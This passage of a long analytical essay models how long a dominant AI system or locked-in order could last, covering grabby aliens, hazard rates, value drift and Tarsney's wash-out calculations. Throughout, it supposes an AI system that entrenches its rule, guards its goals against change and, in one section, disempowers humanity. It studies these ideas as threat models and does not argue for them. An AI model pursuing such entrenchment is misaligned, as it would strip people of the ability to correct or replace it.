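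The model assumes that evolution must complete several very unlikely steps to turn simple matter into an advanced civilisation. The origin of life might be one of these *hard steps*, and the origin of complex cells another. If there are n hard steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time t rises in proportion to tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long has a million times the chance.

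This makes it surprising that humanity appeared so early. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, but small stars can burn for trillions of years, so life on their planets would have far more time to complete the steps. Hanson and his co-authors calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

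The grabby aliens model explains humanity's early appearance by a deadline. Some civilisations become "grabby", meaning they expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from developing there. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can appear, so any that develops independently must do so early, while there is still empty space. This is a selection effect, because people could only find themselves in a region that grabby aliens hadn't yet reached.

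The model needs three numbers:

- The number of hard steps, which Hanson and his co-authors estimate from the timing of major changes in the history of life on Earth.
- How often grabby civilisations appear, which they set by assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates at which such civilisations begin.
- How fast they expand, which must be a large fraction of the speed of light, since astronomers would probably see them otherwise.

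The warning formula for projectiles also applies to civilisations, so those that expand faster are visible for less time before they arrive. If a civilisation started a billion light-years away and expanded at half the speed of light, its light would reach Earth a billion years before its ships did. At 90 per cent of light speed, the gap would be only about 110 million years. Many fast civilisations could therefore exist without anyone on Earth having seen them.

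On these assumptions, Hanson and his co-authors estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), Tristan Cook rebuilt the model using ranges for the uncertain numbers and compared different ways of reasoning from the fact that humans exist. Finnveden and colleagues conclude from his work that the first sighting of another civilisation is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions that favour aliens.

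Either estimate leaves plenty of time for an order to last a million years. Finnveden and colleagues think that over billions of years, aliens are more likely to upset an otherwise stable order than the demands of space travel or unpredictable physical events are.

### Reasons to doubt the model

The estimate depends heavily on planets around small stars. These stars produce strong flares that might strip away a planet's air, and a planet close enough to be warm would usually keep one side facing the star. If such planets can't support complex life, the calculation should exclude most of the very long-lived habitats. The date when humanity appeared would then be less surprising, and there would be less need for a deadline to explain it.

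It's also possible that the "hard steps" weren't improbable. Complex animals need oxygen, which took billions of years to build up in the Earth's air. If evolution depended on slow changes in the environment, the long delays in the history of life don't show that the steps were improbable. We can't easily tell which explanation is right from the timing of events on a single planet.

The model also assumes that humanity is typical of a group of civilisations that nobody has observed. Some philosophers reject this way of reasoning, and others would choose a different group. If civilisations appear at many different dates, some must be early, so humanity's early appearance may need no special explanation.

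We would also expect an empty sky if life hardly ever begins. A commenter on Reflective Disequilibrium suggests that the origin of life may involve a step so improbable that it happens at most once in most regions as large as the observable universe. A dominant AI system would then have the reachable universe to itself. It would also meet no grabby aliens if advanced civilisations usually decide to stay at home.

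These objections make the date of contact very uncertain, but they don't show that contact is unlikely. MacAskill estimates that if all life on Earth died out, there would be around a 50 per cent chance of aliens eventually settling this part of the universe. He also treats this as a reason to consider extinction less bad. His figure is a judgement, not a model's output, but it seems reasonable given how little anyone knows.

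### What contact would do

Finnveden and colleagues expect that territories could stay locked in after contact with aliens if attackers can't take or destroy them. The dominant AI system would stop expanding where it met the aliens and continue to rule everything behind the border. It would no longer be a singleton, though the people it governed might notice no difference.

Contact could still change what the system did. The aliens might have made a scientific discovery that didn't fit the system's model of the world, or they might present a philosophical argument that unsettled it as no earlier argument had. The system could refuse to listen, but it might then miss a warning. The two sides might also agree to rewrite their goals as a compromise. This wouldn't be value drift if the deal served the system's original goal, but the future could be very different from the one its founders had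 planned.

If attack is easier than defence, the system would have to match its neighbours in every respect that mattered for war, including size. A civilisation that had been expanding for twice as long at the same speed would control eight times the volume, although it could use only the resources close enough to reach the border in time. Any resources the system spent on its goals would be unavailable for weapons, so contact could bring back the selection pressure in Hanson's settlement model. An expanding civilisation would also meet more than one neighbour. If it fought ten, with an even chance of surviving each war, its chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 1,000.

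If offence were strong, an AI-run order would also be in danger from its own branches, because one that had drifted could attack the others long before any aliens arrived. Those who think such an order could last for billions of years in space are therefore relying on defence to hold against both those branches and aliens. Assadi, crediting Finnveden, also mentions that the problem of competition would return whenever civilisations from different planets met.

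The case for defence assumes a civilisation that is mature, spread out and well prepared. Humanity is none of these, and it lives on one planet whose orbit is predictable for a very long time. Wiblin thinks an attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely, because nobody has attacked in the past billion years. He expects people could place backups of civilisation in random orbits around the Sun within those thousand years.

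The same condition creates a problem for a system that had stopped its research to protect its goals. If it met aliens who had continued to invent for a billion years, it would have to defend itself with old technology against weapons it had never imagined. A system that expected to meet aliens would have a strong reason to finish its research, despite the risk to its goals, and then settle as much space as possible before others reached it.

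### The era of isolation

The expansion of the universe could eventually end the danger from outsiders. If dark energy keeps its present density, the distance between galaxy groups that aren't bound to each other by gravity will eventually double about every 12 billion years. A signal sent across a gap of more than about 17 billion light-years would never arrive, because the gap would grow faster than the signal could cross it. The nearest groups outside our own are roughly 10 million light-years away, so they would be out of reach after nearly eleven doublings, or about 130 billion years.

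This is close to Ord's prediction, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, that an *era of isolation* will begin in about 150 billion years. Travellers from this galaxy could then reach only a few dozen of its nearest neighbours. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution that dominated such a group of galaxies at the start of the era would never face outside interference again.

Isolation would also permanently separate distant branches. Two branches in different groups of galaxies might follow the same goals forever, but neither could check on or help the other. Each would still have to prevent drift and rebellion within its own group.

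On the standard assumption that the density of dark energy stays constant, the expansion of space would eventually isolate civilisations from one another, but too late to prevent most encounters. If first contact happened 2 billion years from now, neighbouring civilisations would have well over 100 billion years to trade, fight or influence one another before they were separated. If dark energy is thinning out, isolation might come much later, or never.

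## How long is such an order likely to last?

A dominant AI system could end through drift, natural disaster, rebellion, contact with aliens or some combination of these. Nobody can measure its total hazard rate, but we can easily calculate how low the rate would have to be for the system to last a given time. How long it lasts also depends heavily on whether the rate falls as the system ages.

### If the risk stays constant

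If the hazard rate r is the same every year, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−rt). An even chance of lasting that long requires r = ln 2 ÷ t. For a million years, that is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per year. For a trillion years, it is about 7 × 10⁻¹³ per year, or 1 in 1.4 trillion. At that rate, a system running since the Big Bang would have had about a 1 per cent chance of failing by now.

The yearly risks from separate causes add up, so the largest one matters most. Suppose that each year drift has a one in a million chance of ending the order, rebellion one in 100 million, and natural disasters one in a billion. The order's chance of lasting a million years is then 36.4 per cent. Removing all risk of rebellion and natural disaster would raise it only to 36.8 per cent.

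Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns that even a small chance of long survival can require a very low risk in each period. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of extinction per century would have to be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). The same arithmetic applies to the survival of such an order.

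### If nobody knows the rate

Thorstad's calculation assumes a single known rate. Suppose instead that an observer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the rate is 10⁻⁶ per year and a 20 per cent chance that it is 10⁻¹³. The average of these rates is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, which would leave practically no chance of lasting a trillion years. But averaging the rates is a mistake. The observer should average the chances of survival:

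0.8 × e^(−1,000,000) + 0.2 × e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.18

The answer is about 18 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the rate is 10⁻¹³. The table compares this with other beliefs about the rate.

| Belief about the yearly rate | Chance of a million years | Chance of a billion years | Chance of a trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 10⁻⁶ | 37% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
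| 80% on 10⁻⁶, 20% on 10⁻¹³ | 49% | 20% | 18% |
| Anything from 0 to 10⁻⁶, all values equally likely | 63% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| Anything from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³, all orders of magnitude equally likely | 73% | 48% | 23% |

The last two rows both describe someone who is very unsure about the rate, but their estimates for a trillion years differ by a factor of more than 200,000. If all values from 0 to 10⁻⁶ are equally likely, the chance that the rate is below 10⁻¹² is only one in a million. That chance is far higher if all orders of magnitude are equally likely. Any estimate for a trillion years depends mostly on how much probability one gives to extremely low rates.

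Early experience wouldn't help much in telling which rate applies. If the observer in the 80/20 example watched the system survive for a thousand years, the probability of the low rate would rise only from 20 per cent to 20.02 per cent. After a million years it would be about 40 per cent, and after ten million it would be 99.98 per cent.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains why things that have lasted a long time often have a long time left. If a system's failure rate is constant but equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to K, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − e^(−Kt)) ÷ Kt, which is close to 1 ÷ Kt once t is large. The failure rate an observer should expect therefore falls roughly as 1 ÷ t. The real rate never changes, but the longer the system lasts, the more likely it is that its rate was low all along.

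Ord points out that this works over the long run only if the rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. If some unavoidable danger keeps the rate above one in a billion per year, the chance of lasting a trillion years is below e^(−1,000), regardless of one's other assumptions.

He also considers rates that rise with age. Long survival can remain possible if the rate rises as a power of time, such as its square, because the multiplier might be tiny. If the rate rises exponentially, long survival becomes extremely unlikely. Suppose an AI administration starts with a risk of one in a trillion per year, but its software becomes more tangled and the risk doubles every 10,000 years. It would have an even chance of ending within about 255,000 years. Slow decay that compounds could therefore matter more than a much larger constant risk.

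Some writers think that uncertainty should rule out extreme probabilities. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that a very high or very low probability of humans surviving a billion years "would seem overconfident". This is reasonable for humanity as a whole, which could survive in many forms, but less persuasive for one regime with one set of goals. Few people would think it overconfident to give a present-day constitution a very low probability of remaining in force for a billion years. The case that an AI regime could last that long has to rest on specific reasons to think its hazard rate could be extremely low.

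### The condition for lock-in escape velocity

Under MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity, a regime that used each period of control to secure one twice as long would keep lowering its yearly chance of ending. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) adds that control could also deepen, with a group at first only making sure that it stays in power and later beginning to fix particular laws or values.

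Whether this succeeds depends on the risk in each period. Call the risk of losing power during period n qₙ. The chance of getting through N periods is

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_N)

When the risks are small, the regime's chance of surviving all N periods is close to e^(−(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N)). It therefore has some chance of lasting forever only if the risks add up to a finite total over infinitely many periods. If the first period lasts 10 years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, 37 periods cover a little more than a trillion years.

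| Risk of losing power in each period | Chance of a million years | Chance of a trillion years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 17% | 2% | 0 |
| 1% every time | 84% | 69% | 0 |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by the period's number) | 70% | 65% | 0 |
| 10%, then 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% (halving each time) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the first row, the regime's yearly risk falls steadily. A 10 per cent risk spread over 10 years is about 1 per cent per year, and spread over 20 years it is about half that. But each period is also twice as long as the one before, so the risk in each period stays at 10 per cent. In the last row, the yearly risk falls to about a quarter each time. To have a real chance of lasting forever, a regime must more than halve its yearly risk each time its age doubles.

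Usable energy will eventually run out, so a trillion years is a more relevant target than eternity. A regime would have an even chance of lasting that long if its risk of failure in every period were about 1.9 per cent. That is about 1 in 530 per year over the first 10 years, but only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year over the last period, which lasts almost 700 billion years. Competent policing could plausibly keep the risk low enough in the first 10 years, but by the last period the regime would need to have eliminated almost every cause of failure.

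Finnveden and colleagues also expect that a regime could increase its stability gradually, without committing all the resources, having all the technology, or deciding exactly which values to preserve at the start. Its leaders might have to begin early for selfish reasons. If AI made political and technological change much faster, a single year could bring as much turmoil as decades do now, and leaders who only wanted to stay safe for the rest of their lives would need unusually stable institutions. Once they had set up international enforcement and checks on essential AI systems, making that stability last longer might take fairly little extra effort.

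A reader commenting on MacAskill's post points out that the scenario assumes the rulers' motives stay constant. After 20 years in power, human leaders might lose interest in securing the next 40, or disagree about what to preserve. A dominant AI system would be less likely to have this problem if its goals were stable, so lock-in escape velocity depends partly on first preventing value drift. If its values do drift, the system might use each period in power to secure a longer one for goals its founders would no longer recognise.

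### What could stop the risk from falling?

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) uses data storage to show how easily the risk could fall. Someone stores important data on a single hard drive with a 50 per cent chance of failing each year. Every year they add another drive in a separate place and replace any that failed. If the drives fail independently, the data has a 50 per cent chance of getting through the first year, 75 per cent the second, 87.5 per cent the third, and so on. Multiplying these together shows that adding only one drive a year gives the data about a 29 per cent chance of lasting forever.

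This works because the drives fail independently. But Eubanks points out that if there is any constant chance of losing all the drives at once, for example to a giant comet, the chance that the data lasts forever is zero.

A dominant AI system could learn to prevent some of these shared dangers. If it learned to deflect comets, for example, the risk from them would fall over time instead of staying constant. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict events much better than people can, so rulers who used it would be less likely to lose control through a simple mistake. Experience would not help against vacuum decay, which could set a minimum risk for any regime if it is much more likely than the Standard Model implies.

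Ending research might also stop the risk from falling. Eubanks compares a single intelligent system with a population of varied copies. Suppose acting is safe on every odd-numbered turn except turn 999, when it is fatal. A single system that has acted safely on the previous 499 odd turns will probably act on turn 999 too. In a varied population, some members will happen to skip that turn, and their descendants will continue the population. A single system has to discover the exception before turn 999, so Eubanks concludes that it must keep getting better at prediction.

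A dominant AI system with a million identical copies would be as vulnerable to its own mistakes as a single copy, since every copy would make the same ones. It could vary its copies or continue its research, but either would put its goals at greater risk. If it did neither, it could still eliminate the dangers it already understood, but its risk from unknown dangers would stay roughly constant. If that remaining risk were one in a billion per year, the system would have about a 0.1% chance of failing within a million years and would almost certainly fail within a trillion.

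Eubanks also draws on Alan Turing's proof that no general method can predict, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). He infers that a system able to rewrite itself can't be sure it will never delete its own rule against self-destruction. The proof gives this only limited support, because it doesn't rule out predicting what a particular program will do. A cautious system could make only changes whose effects it could check. It would improve more slowly, but the halting problem wouldn't prevent it from surviving.

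Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change most likely to persist. On Cold Takes, he argues that advanced technology could greatly reduce other sources of change. A society of digital people could even live in a virtual environment that resets itself whenever anything important changes, but an outside power could still attack the computers running it.

He adds that competition might also end, for instance if the first group to develop very advanced AI gained a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress within months, or if the major powers agreed to divide the galaxy. Distant branches of civilization or aliens could still restart competition.

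A constant rate of disruption is a poor model of alien contact. The danger might be almost zero for a billion years, rise sharply when civilisations meet, and then fall again if they agree on a border. If contact carried a 30 per cent risk of disruption and nothing else threatened the system, the system would have a 70 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Its chance would be much lower if it faced a small danger that never went away.

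### What published estimates cover

Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about preserving information and preventing outside disruption "solid". They are somewhat less certain that AI systems can be aligned and kept aligned, because they know of no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift.

They are most confident that a stagnant civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that people could make a society stable for a trillion years. They say their arguments fairly robustly support at least a 20 per cent chance that stability on this scale is feasible.

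That 20 per cent is the minimum chance that anyone could build such an order. The chance that one will exist is the 20 per cent multiplied by the chance that someone succeeds in building it if it is possible. If that second chance were 25 per cent, for example, the overall chance would be 5 per cent. The 20 per cent minimum seems reasonable, given how little anyone knows about mature technology. The "more likely than not" judgement is harder to accept, because a trillion-year order would have to prevent drift as well as preserve data, and the arguments that it could prevent drift are weaker.

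Caplan's 5 per cent estimate for world totalitarianism, on Econlib, is for a regime that lasts at least a thousand years. An even chance of lasting that long requires a hazard rate of about 1 in 1,400 per year, a billion times the rate required for a trillion years. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* predicts that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be permanent.

In his 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the reduction to come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover, such as a global concentration of power or the settlement of space. This is a fairly strong claim about how much could soon be settled, but it doesn't require any single regime to last. The winner of a contest between two countries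 might have a lasting influence even if its system of government later changed completely.

Karnofsky is more hesitant. He thinks the possibility of lock-in raises the stakes of this century, but says on Cold Takes that he is "far from confident". He also thinks most of his wider argument would hold without it, because even if the future remained unpredictable for billions of years, this century could still be humanity's last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

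Someone could also expect some kinds of lock-in while doubting that any group will be immortal, meaning that it never dies, decays or changes and always keeps about the same amount of power. For example, early decisions about who owns the stars could have permanent effects even if every government that made them disappeared. This position fits the arithmetic well, since a lasting effect doesn't always need one organisation to avoid every possible failure.

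### Would a stable state eventually arrive?

Even if few people want a permanent order, there may be a great deal of time for someone to create one. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect society to enter a stable state eventually if its yearly chance of doing so stays fixed. At a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year, the probability of avoiding it for 100,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that a society that opposes lock-in has to keep opposing it forever, while one that favours it might need only a few years to make it permanent.

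MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The comparison is useful for showing that past change does not prove that change will continue. But the ball settles because friction takes away its energy, whereas a civilisation could keep finding new resources and new sources of conflict for a very long time. The comparison therefore depends on MacAskill's separate reasons for expecting the causes of change to weaken.

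If a dominant AI system has a constant chance each year of losing control, it will almost certainly lose it eventually. Suppose an open world has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of falling under such a system, and each system has a one in a million chance per year of ending. Over a long enough period, the world would spend about 99 per cent of its time under AI rule, but a single system would not usually last much more than a million years. Each new system might have different goals, so the first system's founders would not have determined the long-run future.

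If such orders differed in how long they lasted, the durable ones would account for most of the time spent under any of them. A type of order that arose a tenth as often as another but lasted a thousand times as long would account for about 100 times as many years. The goals in force for most of that time would then be whichever were easiest to preserve, whether or not anyone had thought them good.

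Extinction is another state that a civilisation can't leave, and it might come before a stable order does. If each year the chance of entering a stable order is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of extinction is 1 in a million, the order comes first about 99 per cent of the time. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, that figure falls to about 9 per cent.

The argument that the world will eventually become stable is strong if at least one stable state is permanent and people keep having chances to enter it. Nobody has shown that a world dominated by an AI system would be permanent. An open society could also reduce its chance of entering a permanent state by making power harder to seize.

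## If disruption is likely, do present choices still affect the far future?

Suppose two groups are racing to build the first dominant AI system, and one would give its system much better goals than the other would. If drift, rebellion or some other disruption would end either system within a few thousand years, which group won may make no difference to people living in a million years. This is one version of the *wash-out objection*, which says that the predictable effects of present actions fade over time, so people should choose between actions mainly by their near-term effects. The objection challenges *longtermism*, roughly the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very long-run future.

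Unpredictable effects can last. Someone who catches a later bus may change who meets whom, and so which people exist in a thousand years. But she has no reason to expect the change to be good or bad, so the possible benefits and harms cancel out when she compares her options. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) therefore state the objection in terms of *expected value*, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They agree that differences in expected value fade over time for some decisions, but deny that this happens when a society decides how to spend its resources.

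### States that tend to persist

Their argument depends on *persistent states*. A state of the world is persistent if the expected time before the world leaves it is extremely long. If the world might soon settle into one of several persistent states, some much better than others, an action can have lasting effects by changing which one is likely. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* points out that this doesn't require predicting what will happen in the far future, because the world could enter some of these states fairly soon.

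Extinction is the clearest example. Another is a world controlled by an artificial superintelligence. Greaves and MacAskill think such a world could last as long as civilisation does. How good it would be depends largely on the system's goals.

They cautiously suggest that an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in the coming century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. Every $100 would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. If the future population is 10¹⁴ people, their lowest estimate, that $100 would save an average of 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives if it were spent on malaria nets.

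The lowest estimate assumes 10 billion lives per century for a million years. But on the same figures, the AI spending would do as much good as the nets if its effect lasted only about 250 years. Disruption therefore seriously weakens this argument only if money changes the odds much less than Greaves and MacAskill suppose.

### Tarsney's nullifying events

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney makes far more pessimistic assumptions about what money can do. He then calculates how frequent disruptions would have to be before long-term effects stopped mattering most.

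He considers actions meant to put the world into a better state instead of a worse one. An *exogenous nullifying event* is a later event that cancels the difference such an action made. A negative event puts the world into the worse state, and a positive event into the better one. "Exogenous" means only that the event's probability doesn't depend on which action people choose now, so the cause could still be something civilisation does to itself, such as a war.

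For example, a donation might help to prevent a pandemic that would have wiped out humanity. If a negative event such as vacuum decay destroys civilisation 50,000 years later, the donation stops making a difference, because there would be no civilisation from then on in either case. The donation could also stop making a difference after a positive event, such as another intelligent species evolving on Earth or aliens arriving to settle it, because Earth would then have had a civilisation even without the donation.

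An action has a lasting effect only if the state it brings about persists and the state that would otherwise have existed would have persisted too. Tarsney calls the second requirement *complement persistence*. If an action puts a better AI system in power instead of a worse one, for example, the effect ends if the better system loses power or if the worse one would by then have given way to something just as good. If r is the combined yearly rate of both kinds of event, the chance that the action still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt).

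### One million dollars, spent two ways

Tarsney compares two donations of $1 million. One pays for public health programmes in poor countries and produces 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year of life in good health. The other pays for work, such as pandemic research, to prevent catastrophes that would end civilisation. He counts only the second donation's benefits after t = 0, which he sets 1,000 years from now.

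The prevention money changes the probability that civilisation survives those 1,000 years by p. Tarsney assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, it could raise this probability by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of the labour available in that time, which gives p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He calls this a very conservative lower bound. An 80,000 Hours estimate he cites implies p = 10⁻⁷, 5 million times higher.

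In the *steady-state model*, people never settle other stars, and civilisation produces the same value every year until a final date T. The expected value of the prevention money is

EV = p × vₑ × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = p × vₑ × (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r

where vₑ is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, which Tarsney sets at 6 billion QALYs. He sets T at 500 million years, about the earliest date at which the Sun might make the Earth uninhabitable.

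In the *cubic-growth model*, civilisation spreads in every direction at a constant speed s, starting at time t₀:

EV = p × ∫₀ᵀ [vₑ + vₛ × n(s × (t − t₀))] × e^(−rt) dt

Here vₛ is the yearly value per settled star, and n(x) is the number of stars within x light-years of Earth. That number grows with volume, so as x³. Tarsney uses one density of stars out to 130,000 light-years, which covers the Milky Way, and a density about 76,000 times lower beyond it. He assumes that settlement begins at t₀ = 0 and moves at a tenth of the speed of light, and that each star supports 300 million people on average. He sets T at 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars burn out.

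The table shows the value of the prevention money if the public health money is worth 1.

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Steady-state model | Cubic-growth model |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 | 450 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.9 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

Prevention becomes the better choice when r is below about 1 in 7,400 per year in the cubic-growth model. In the steady-state model, r has to be below about 1 in 83 million per year, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding for a civilisation confined to one planet.

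The thresholds are so far apart because, if civilisation is expanding, a low rate makes the effect of prevention last longer and reach a time when there is much more to affect. While settlers are still filling the Milky Way, the value of prevention is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ r⁴, so a rate ten times lower makes prevention about 10,000 times more valuable. In the steady-state model, the same reduction makes prevention at most ten times more valuable.

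Even when prevention has the higher expected value, its effects may not last for billions of years. At r = 10⁻⁵ in the cubic-growth model, 99 per cent of the expected value comes in the first million years or so. Tarsney therefore sees some reason to be a longtermist about thousands or millions of years without being one about billions or trillions.

The steady-state result also depends heavily on his cautious inputs. If $1 million could change the odds of survival by one in ten billion, and the future Earth produced 100 times as much value as it does today, prevention would be the better option at any rate below about 0.006 per year, or 1 in 170.

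### Where the small probabilities come in

Nobody knows r, or whether people will ever settle other stars. Tarsney thinks r is probably below 1 in 100 per year but sees no clear reason to rule out values as low as 10⁻²⁰. He therefore asks what minimum probability a reasonable person should give to the conditions most favourable to longtermism.

He suggests at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the cubic-growth model is right and, if it is, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is no higher than 10⁻⁶. The chance that both are true is therefore at least one in a million. If they are, prevention is worth 47 million times as much as public health, so this possibility alone makes prevention worth about 47 times as much on average.

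Tarsney also suggests at least a one in a million chance that civilisation will surround stars with computers that run simulated minds. Each star could then support the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy human lives. Adding this possibility to the other two conditions makes prevention at least 150 billion times better than public health. But nearly all of that advantage comes from a combination of conditions with a probability of one in a trillion.

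The money must also change whether civilisation survives, which has a probability of only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ on Tarsney's figures. The probability that it does so and that all three conditions hold is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. This is less likely than winning three separate lotteries with one ticket each, at odds of one in a hundred million per ticket.

Tarsney proposes measuring how much a choice depends on such long shots by removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, a little at a time, until a different option comes out ahead. On some reasonable views, removing outcomes with a total probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less might be enough to make public health the better choice. On more optimistic views, it would take removing 10⁻⁸ or more. He concludes that longtermism survives the objection if people simply maximise expected value, but perhaps only because of tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

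### A choice between two AI systems

The same reasoning applies to the race between the two groups. Suppose the world is better by a constant amount D every year under the better dominant AI system than under the worse one. If events that would cancel the difference happen at a constant yearly rate r, the expected total difference is

D × ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) dt = D ÷ r

In the table, D is 600 million QALYs per year, a tenth of Tarsney's figure for all of civilisation today. The last column assumes that $1 million can raise the chance of getting the better system by one in ten billion.

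| Yearly rate r | Expected total difference | Chance it lasts a million years | Expected gain from $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 × D | Practically zero | 60 QALYs |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million × D | 37% | 60,000 QALYs |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion × D | 99.9% | 60 million QALYs |

On these figures, the money does more good than Tarsney's public health programmes if r is below about 6 in a million per year. A system with a hazard rate of one in a million per year would almost certainly fall within 10 million years, yet the choice between the two systems would still matter. So even if every order eventually ends, the wash-out objection holds only if disruption comes early enough relative to how much people can influence the outcome now.

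Even if the annual chance of disruption is 10⁻³, the expected total effect of a present choice equals 1,000 years of the difference it makes each year. A donor who can barely change the odds would still get a poor return, but the expected effect is enormous for a government or company that is about to decide the system's goals.

The formula is less reliable if the two systems aren't equally stable. Suppose the better one has a hazard rate of 10⁻⁹ per year and the worse one 10⁻⁶. If the worse system's fall would always bring the better one to power, choosing the better one now gains only about 1 million × D, because it would have arrived anyway. If either system's fall would instead lead to an ordinary open society, halfway between them in value, the better system would improve on that society by D ÷ 2 per year for an expected billion years, for a total gain of about 500 million × D. What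 usually follows a disruption can therefore matter as much as how often disruptions happen.

The rate r should also exclude disruptions that don't cancel the difference. If the better system spreads tolerant values and then loses power, a later society might still be better as a result. The original choice could also stop mattering without either system losing power, if both would end up pursuing the same goals.

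Tarsney suggests that preventing extinction usually has longer-lasting effects than reforming institutions or values, because later generations can more easily undo reforms or make the same reforms anyway. A dominant AI system might be an exception, since it could protect its institutions and values from such changes. Whether it could do so well enough depends on the hazard rate, and nobody has good evidence about that rate.

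### Is extinction a special case?

Many people who accept the wash-out objection make an exception for extinction. They think nobody can predict how to make a surviving civilisation better over millions of years, but that preventing extinction clearly has a permanent effect, because nothing else would take humanity's place. MacAskill replies in his 2025 Forethought essay that extinction isn't special in this way.

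If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would eventually develop intelligence and technology and rebuild civilisation. It would have hundreds of millions of years to do so. Even if no species did, he puts the chance of aliens settling this part of the universe at roughly 50 per cent.

If both chances were exactly 50 per cent, this region would stay empty after human extinction only a quarter of the time. Someone who expected a replacement civilisation to be as good as a human one should then value preventing extinction 75 per cent less than if no replacement were possible. MacAskill gives the same figure as an example of how large the reduction might be.

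This greatly reduces the importance of extinction, but it doesn't make the effects of extinction fade quickly. A 50 per cent chance of a new intelligent species within 500 million years is equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per year, which is well below the threshold in Tarsney's steady-state model. Even if replacement is almost as likely as not, it could take so long that human survival would matter for an extremely long time.

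MacAskill's argument is a bigger problem for people who want to prevent an AI takeover but think it hopeless to improve the future in other ways. An AI system that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build a large civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks this would be bad in the long run is therefore predicting that a distant AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that prediction but rule out any view about whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

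A critic could reply that an AI with alien goals would differ from humans far more than two human powers differ from each other. MacAskill answers that human-run futures could also vary enormously in value. This seems right, but knowing that outcomes could vary widely isn't enough to work out which country's dominance would lead to better ones. He has shown that the sceptic's position is inconsistent, but not that people can reliably compare futures dominated by different countries.

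According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the world is at least as likely to become locked in this century as humanity is to go extinct. The paper also describes a case in which preventing extinction might be the wrong choice. Creating a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian character would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times, so the loss would be larger than the gain. If the authoritarian effects faded, and reduced value during less than a fifth of the future (measured by how much value it contains), the world government would be the better choice, so even this decision depends on how long institutions last.

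MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, which would still leave much of the uncertainty unresolved. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the typical distance from the mean would fall by only about 18 per cent. His estimate also includes all the uncertainty that will be resolved this century, which may be much more than anyone can deliberately influence.

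### If the risk of catastrophe stays high

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that people who are very worried about catastrophe should place less value on preventing it. The argument begins with a simple model in which the value of reducing risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is.

Suppose each century that civilisation survives has value v, and the risk of catastrophe is the same r in every century, including this one. The expected value of the future is v × (1 − r) ÷ r. If people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, they raise the chance of surviving it by f × r. Surviving it gives access to a future worth v ÷ r, so the gain is

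f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The risk r cancels out because a higher risk gives people more to prevent this century but also means that civilisation will probably end soon afterwards. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century of civilisation.

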